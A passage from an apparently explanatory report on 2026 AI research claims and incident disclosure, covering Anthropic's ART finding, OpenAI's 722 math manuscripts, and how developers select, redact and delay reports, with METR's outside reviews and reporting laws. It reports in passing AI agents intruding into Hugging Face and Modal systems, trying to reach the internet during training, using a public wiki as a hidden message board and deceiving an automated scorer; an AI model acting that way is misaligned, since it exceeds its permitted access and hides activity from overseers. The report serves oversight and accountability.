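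Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts. If this is correct, Claude and the Copenhagen group found the same system independently. Mestre would still have been first, but the result would demonstrate Claude's ability as well as a new discovery would.

Outsiders cannot confirm the reply without seeing the training data. A rerun with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen discovery might help. If the older model also found ART, a leak would be an unlikely explanation, but if it did not, it might have failed only because it was weaker.

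It is also unclear how much the instructions guided the agents, because Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. High-level direction could mean a request to look for anything unusual near these enzymes or a request to look for repeated DNA beside them, and the first would leave much more to the agents.

Anthropic was more open about another biology project. Its post *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the initial prompt and says that people chose the 15 targets Claude had to design proteins for. Two models had overall success rates above 20%, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. For ART, readers know that 20 candidates produced one announced system, but not how many of the other 19 turned out to be errors or already known.

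### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results and all came from an unreleased model. OpenAI first tested its models on competition problems. Once the models could solve those, its staff assembled sets of unsolved problems from the hardest areas of research, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report that draws on the New York Times. The manuscripts came from tests on about 4,000 such problems.

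OpenAI says most of its math results came from a single agent given a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which customers can buy. On this account, people chose the problems, but nobody split a typical problem into steps or corrected the model while it worked on a proof.

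Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give figures for how much OpenAI claimed and how much a computer had checked:

| Stage | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Families of results published | 372 | 9% |
| Claimed as full solutions | About 234 | 6% |
| With a complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 4% |

A partial result can also have a proof in Lean, so the last two groups may only partly overlap. The number of Lean proofs is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 at the time of the release. OpenAI promised to add more, which may explain why the two sources differ, but they may also have counted differently.

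The three-hour average covers only successes. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI spent about 12,000 hours of reasoning on 4,000 problems, or 32 hours for each published family. That is still very little for a result that had resisted experts for decades. The 9% may understate the model's success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved lesser problems. OpenAI has not released the list of problems it posed. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to publish the ones the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

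Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model had a larger part in setting the goal, but some of its solutions would be less impressive because experts had never tried those questions. The model did not pose the famous problems in the collection, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science.

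### Lean proofs and human readers

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the faults in its own audit. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 papers, but this is a lower limit on the share of bad papers, because experts had read only a few closely. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

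Checking the manuscripts is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. Some of the texts are also hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the beginning of a new era for mathematics.

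Even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows why this matters. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

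The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute like the one over ART. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Lean cannot settle the dispute because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

An earlier episode shows that an AI's correct proof may already have been published by someone else. In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. A repeat on that scale is very unlikely with the 2026 manuscripts, because they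 include results that specialists regard as far beyond anything in the literature. A few of the more obscure results could still turn out to be known.

One of the most important manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that this function never equals zero where the real part of its input is greater than one half. The manuscript claims to prove this for real parts greater than 7/8. Earlier proofs excluded zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part of the input grows.

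Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI. That makes it much stronger evidence of what the model can do than an unread manuscript, but weaker evidence of what the model does alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the zeta result among the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure and says that people edited the text to make it readable.

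## How disclosures are selected, redacted and checked

Outsiders can check most evidence about agents only after someone has noticed what an agent did, judged it worth reporting and cleared an account for release. OpenAI, for example, published 722 mathematical manuscripts but not the list of problems its model had failed to solve.

Small differences at each step compound. Suppose agents produce 100 impressive results and 100 serious failures. Each result has a 90% chance of passing each of the three steps, and each failure has a 50% chance. The public would hear of about 73 results and 12 or 13 failures, so about 85% of the published cases would be successes even though only half of all cases were.

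### Who decides and what they stand to gain

Developers decide how many old transcripts to search. A search costs money and may turn up something embarrassing, but a company that finds a problem can fix it before it happens again. A competitor's admission can also affect the decision. Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, when being found out later would probably have looked worse than disclosing any problems itself.

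Victims have a stronger reason to disclose an intrusion, because their customers may need to protect themselves, but they also risk losing those customers. Hugging Face published an account of the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Victims who never notice an intrusion, like the two that Anthropic reached in July, cannot report it.

When staff notice something, the developer usually decides whether it counts as an incident. Branch (2026) objects in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what outside researchers and officials learn. Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours regulation.

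Lawyers, security staff and executives have reasons to cut details from a company's report, because details can expose the company to lawsuits, help attackers or reveal methods to competitors. But the company can also gain from an alarming report. Customers and investors who read that its agents broke into well-defended servers learn how capable those agents are.

Anthropic had motives both to overstate and to understate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the company was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever, and investors might welcome a faster pace. But a twofold acceleration would meet a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

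METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speedup below a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was also just below two, as Brinsa reports, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. The public version left out this doubt, and METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

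The same report shows that companies sometimes volunteer unflattering facts. thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. That praise assumes Anthropic did not silently omit the most alarming information, and readers of the public version cannot check whether it did.

### Delays from event to disclosure

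The time between an event and its disclosure depends heavily on who notices it first:

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read data on a Hugging Face production server | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | The victim |
| Agents ran commands in a Modal customer's workspace | 9 July | 29 July | 20 days | A Reuters report |
| OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet during training | From 8 May | August | About 3 months | The developer |
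| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | From 24 May | Around the start of September | Over 3 months | Outside researchers |
| Oldest of the cases Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | The developer |
| Anthropic's case involving an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | 7 to 8 months | The developer |

Branch gives the date of the Reuters report on Modal. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI described the training incidents in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference.

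Hugging Face, the victim, published its account much sooner than any of the developers did. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because Hugging Face was dealing with an attack in progress, while Anthropic found its cases in old records. Most of the delay in the January case came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, since staff found it in August and the company disclosed it the following month. OpenAI's training incidents are different, because its staff had traced the activity to a message board by late June.

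The table also leaves out every event that is still secret, so the true average delay must be longer. Incidents that a company never discovers or publishes have no end date for the delay, so no average can include them.

Delays matter more when models improve quickly. When progress is twice as fast, a three-month delay spans as much improvement as a six-month delay did before. Brinsa adds that a model may already be helping staff build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous model. METR therefore recorded the date each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

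Outside reviewers can publish quickly once they have the evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion published ten days after their last visit to OpenAI, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic a week after its access ended.

### Two reviews on different terms

METR was involved in both of the most detailed outside reviews of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave it very different access:

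| | OpenAI: the Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic: acceleration of research |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks |
| Scope | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | Whether progress had sped up, and how much was due to AI |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and staff interviews |
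| Access to models | No queries to the main model | No access to unreleased models, and METR did not ask for it |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| What was redacted | Little that mattered to the conclusions, apart from noted exceptions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI chose dates that excluded the training incidents in May and the later compromise of its own systems. The review also did not cover the company's investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers could therefore establish what the agents did in July, but not whether OpenAI had responded well to earlier warnings or whether its remedies would work.

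The reviewers were also seriously limited by having no access to the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. The reviewers therefore could not repeat part of the run with different instructions to test an explanation. Anthropic revised its account of Mythos 5 after experiments of this kind, so OpenAI's explanation of its agents' motives might also have changed if the reviewers had been able to run them.

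OpenAI widened access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the reviewers back after they questioned, in their first private report, how it had assembled the data. In their second report they noted missing material, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on the third visit. Reviewers without legal powers can therefore still obtain more evidence by pointing out gaps, if the company wants a credible result.

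METR could see much more at Anthropic than it could publish. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

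His argument is plausible, but outsiders need the redacted facts to judge whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can know that METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, but they have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

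The OpenAI report contains far more of its evidence, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so the reviewers had to paraphrase some of the others.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR begins each review by stating whether redactions affected its conclusions. In the acceleration assessment, METR says it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

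These statements help because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a report with no visible gaps is complete or heavily edited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the four companies removed anything important to the conclusions. The acceleration assessment states the opposite, so readers can place less weight on the details of METR's argument.

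A redaction statement covers only information that the reviewers had, so it does not cover documents that a company declined to provide. Readers also cannot tell from the statement whether the redacted evidence would make them more or less worried than METR was. Descriptions of the redacted evidence can help, but METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information.

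A company's right to veto publication creates a different problem, because an unpublished review gives readers no statement at all. Anthropic had this right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of its August report. The review states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but not whether its facts were complete.

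Suppose ten such reviews take place and three reach unfavourable conclusions. If companies veto publication of two of those three, the public sees eight reviews, one of them unfavourable. The share of unfavourable conclusions would then appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%, even if every published review were honest and unredacted.

Anthropic gave up the veto in new terms it announced in October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts of their reports. The third adds access similar to an employee's.

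METR is in the third tier, and six of its staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require only "narrowly defined" redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in the first tier.

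These terms are better for readers than a veto, but they don't resolve the hardest disagreement. A source told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks. The causes of Anthropic's acceleration are an example. If the most important evidence is a trade secret, even a narrow redaction can remove it.

### Whether company-approved reviews are independent

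Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that the basic weakness of the OpenAI review is its dependence on the company's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the intrusion had done so at OpenAI's discretion. NDTV reports that experts are similarly concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. It adds that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

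A reviewer may also soften a report to be invited back. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid METR, which is funded by donations, but METR does accept free use of models and used about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI review. Those credits went into the analysis, and a donor could replace them. The need for future access is probably the larger pressure, because only the company can provide its unreleased models and private transcripts.

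Wijk and colleagues at METR write that their work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from sharing information about serious incidents. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR says that companies could withdraw without public notice, that it set a high bar for contesting redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims.

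It accepts such terms because the alternative may be no outside review. Without that review in the OpenAI case, the public would have had only the company's account and Hugging Face's server records, and neither could have provided an outside reading of the agents' messages to one another.

METR has also reached conclusions that a company would not have chosen. METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR also expressed doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So the pressure has not prevented serious criticism. It is more likely to affect tone, emphasis and what reviewers leave out, so reassuring findings deserve more caution than critical ones.

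Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, proposes that reviewers publish enough evidence for others to judge their work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra says investigators should instead produce evidence about open questions, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust reviewers not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on every difficult question.

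Open evidence would also let competitors copy safety methods that work, and expose reviewers who were incompetent or too friendly to a company. Cotra considers the Hugging Face report a reasonable attempt at this standard, although it did not include the prompts for the AI tools that did much of the analysis. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came six weeks after her 25 September essay, fell well short of the standard, and Infobae reports that METR acknowledged this.

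### What the law requires

Reporting laws could remove some of developers' discretion over what to disclose, but the laws' definitions exclude many of the events of 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

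In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and the agents aimed most of their deception at an automated scorer. This helps explain why Covino and colleagues doubt that state laws could compel answers about the intrusion.

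The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Anthropic's January case, the deadline would have limited the delay after August but not the seven months before. The reports are confidential. California requires developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators in their risk assessments, but does not require an audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. This would bring information to officials sooner, but it would not help with events that nobody has detected.

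The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying Code of Practice sets a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, a category that fits the Hugging Face case better than California's focus on injury. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. These duties would reduce developers' control over whether regulators hear of an incident and whether anyone else tests a model, but they would not ensure that the public sees the results.

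The US government's pre-release cyber reviews have the same limitation. A government tester can check a developer's claims about a dangerous model, but if the White House keeps the details of the scheme secret, outsiders cannot tell which tests were run or what result would have delayed the model's release.

### An investigator with legal powers

Branch wants Congress to require standard incident reports, independent assessments of safety claims, and pre-release tests of models that can carry out cyber operations on their own. Standard reports would make it harder for a company to decide that it need not report an embarrassing event. Branch also wants Congress to obtain the existing technical findings, especially those on the period after Hugging Face had shut the agents out but before OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own. OpenAI's terms excluded most of that period from the outside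 review.

Arnold and Llerena propose a permanent federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The new body would have expert staff and could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. Several state attorneys general have expressed interest in the Hugging Face case, but Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

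The proposal would protect developers by allowing an investigation only after a clear trigger, limiting it to the incident and giving some confidential information legal protection. A single agency would lead the investigation to avoid duplicate inquiries. Investigators could still see protected material, but the public might not, so Congress would have to decide how much evidence to include in the final report.

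In the OpenAI investigation, such a body's own investigators would have chosen the dates and questions, and OpenAI could not have ended their access. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after a crash. An equivalent rule for AI could require developers to keep transcripts and a working copy of the model, and to let investigators run it in a secure environment.

The body could still investigate an incident only after someone noticed it. In Anthropic's January case, a federal investigator would have had nothing to investigate until August unless the law also required developers to search their transcripts regularly.
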